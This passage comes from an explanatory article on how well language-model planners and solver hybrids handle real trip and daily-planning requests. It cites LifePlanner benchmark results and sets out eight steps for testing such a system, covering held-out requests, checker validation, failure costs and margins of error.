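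Real requests add another source of error, because the system first has to find the relevant facts. *LifePlanner* (Dong, Peng and colleagues, 2026) combined a map of about 3,600 places with some 200,000 social-media posts and comments. A request might call for a café with short-legged dogs, which no standard database lists. Across ten models, the average pass rate fell from 89.4% on simple lookups to 40.2% on tasks with implicit constraints and preferences. On the hardest trip-design tasks, the best model, GPT-5.4, passed 28.6%. The reported percentages are consistent with a set of 35 tasks, so its lead over the next four models was probably a single task.

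The models rarely invented facts, but they often failed to find the ones they needed. Their score for finding the required information fell from 96.5% on simple lookups to 64.6% on the hardest level. A solver can't make up for missing facts. If a hybrid finds the right facts for 70% of such requests, and encodes and solves 76% of those correctly, it succeeds on only 53% overall.

### Testing a new system

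No published pass rate can tell a developer how a new system will do with its own users, data and time limit. A useful test needs a few hundred requests and takes these steps:

1. **Collect requests in users' own words.** Include impossible ones about as often as they occur in practice. Set half of the requests aside until the end, so that nobody adjusts the prompts to fit them.

2. **Write the reference encodings.** Two people should encode each request separately, including any implicit needs. If they disagree about what the user meant, the request is ambiguous, and the right response may be a question.

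3. **Test the checker on good plans.** Qi and colleagues found that enforcing their database's full visit lengths would have failed 26% of the timed visits in their own reference plans, so they relaxed the rule. Without this step, a developer may blame the planner for errors in the checker.

4. **Compare several versions of the system.** Run direct planning, direct planning with a checker and retries, the full hybrid, the hybrid with reference encodings, and the hybrid with a much longer time limit. Use the same language model and data for all of them, and count the model's response time in the limit. In the example with 80% faithful encodings and 95% solved in time, the full hybrid would score 76%, reference encodings would raise this to 95%, and unlimited time would raise it to at most 80%. That developer should work on translation.

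5. **Record what kind of failure occurred.** Count correct plans, wrong plans, missing plans, correct refusals and wrong refusals separately, and estimate what each failure costs. Suppose a wrong plan does five times as much harm as no plan. A hybrid with 19 wrong plans and five missing ones then has a cost of 100. A direct planner with 22 wrong plans and none missing has a cost of 110, even though it succeeds more often, at 78% compared with 76%.

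6. **Ask the users.** Show the people who wrote the requests plans from each version, without saying which is which. They can judge the pace of a day or the choice of a restaurant, and they may notice a requirement that both encoders missed.

7. **Measure the uncertainty.** With 100 requests, a pass rate of 76% has a 95% margin of error of about eight points either way. With 400 requests, the margin is about four. Comparing versions on the same requests gives a clearer result, because the developer can count how many failures the hybrid fixes and how many new ones it causes. Each request should also run several times, since a hosted model can give different answers to the same prompt.

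8. **Repeat the test when the language model changes.** As the PlanBench comparison showed, a solver that greatly helps one model may add almost nothing to another.
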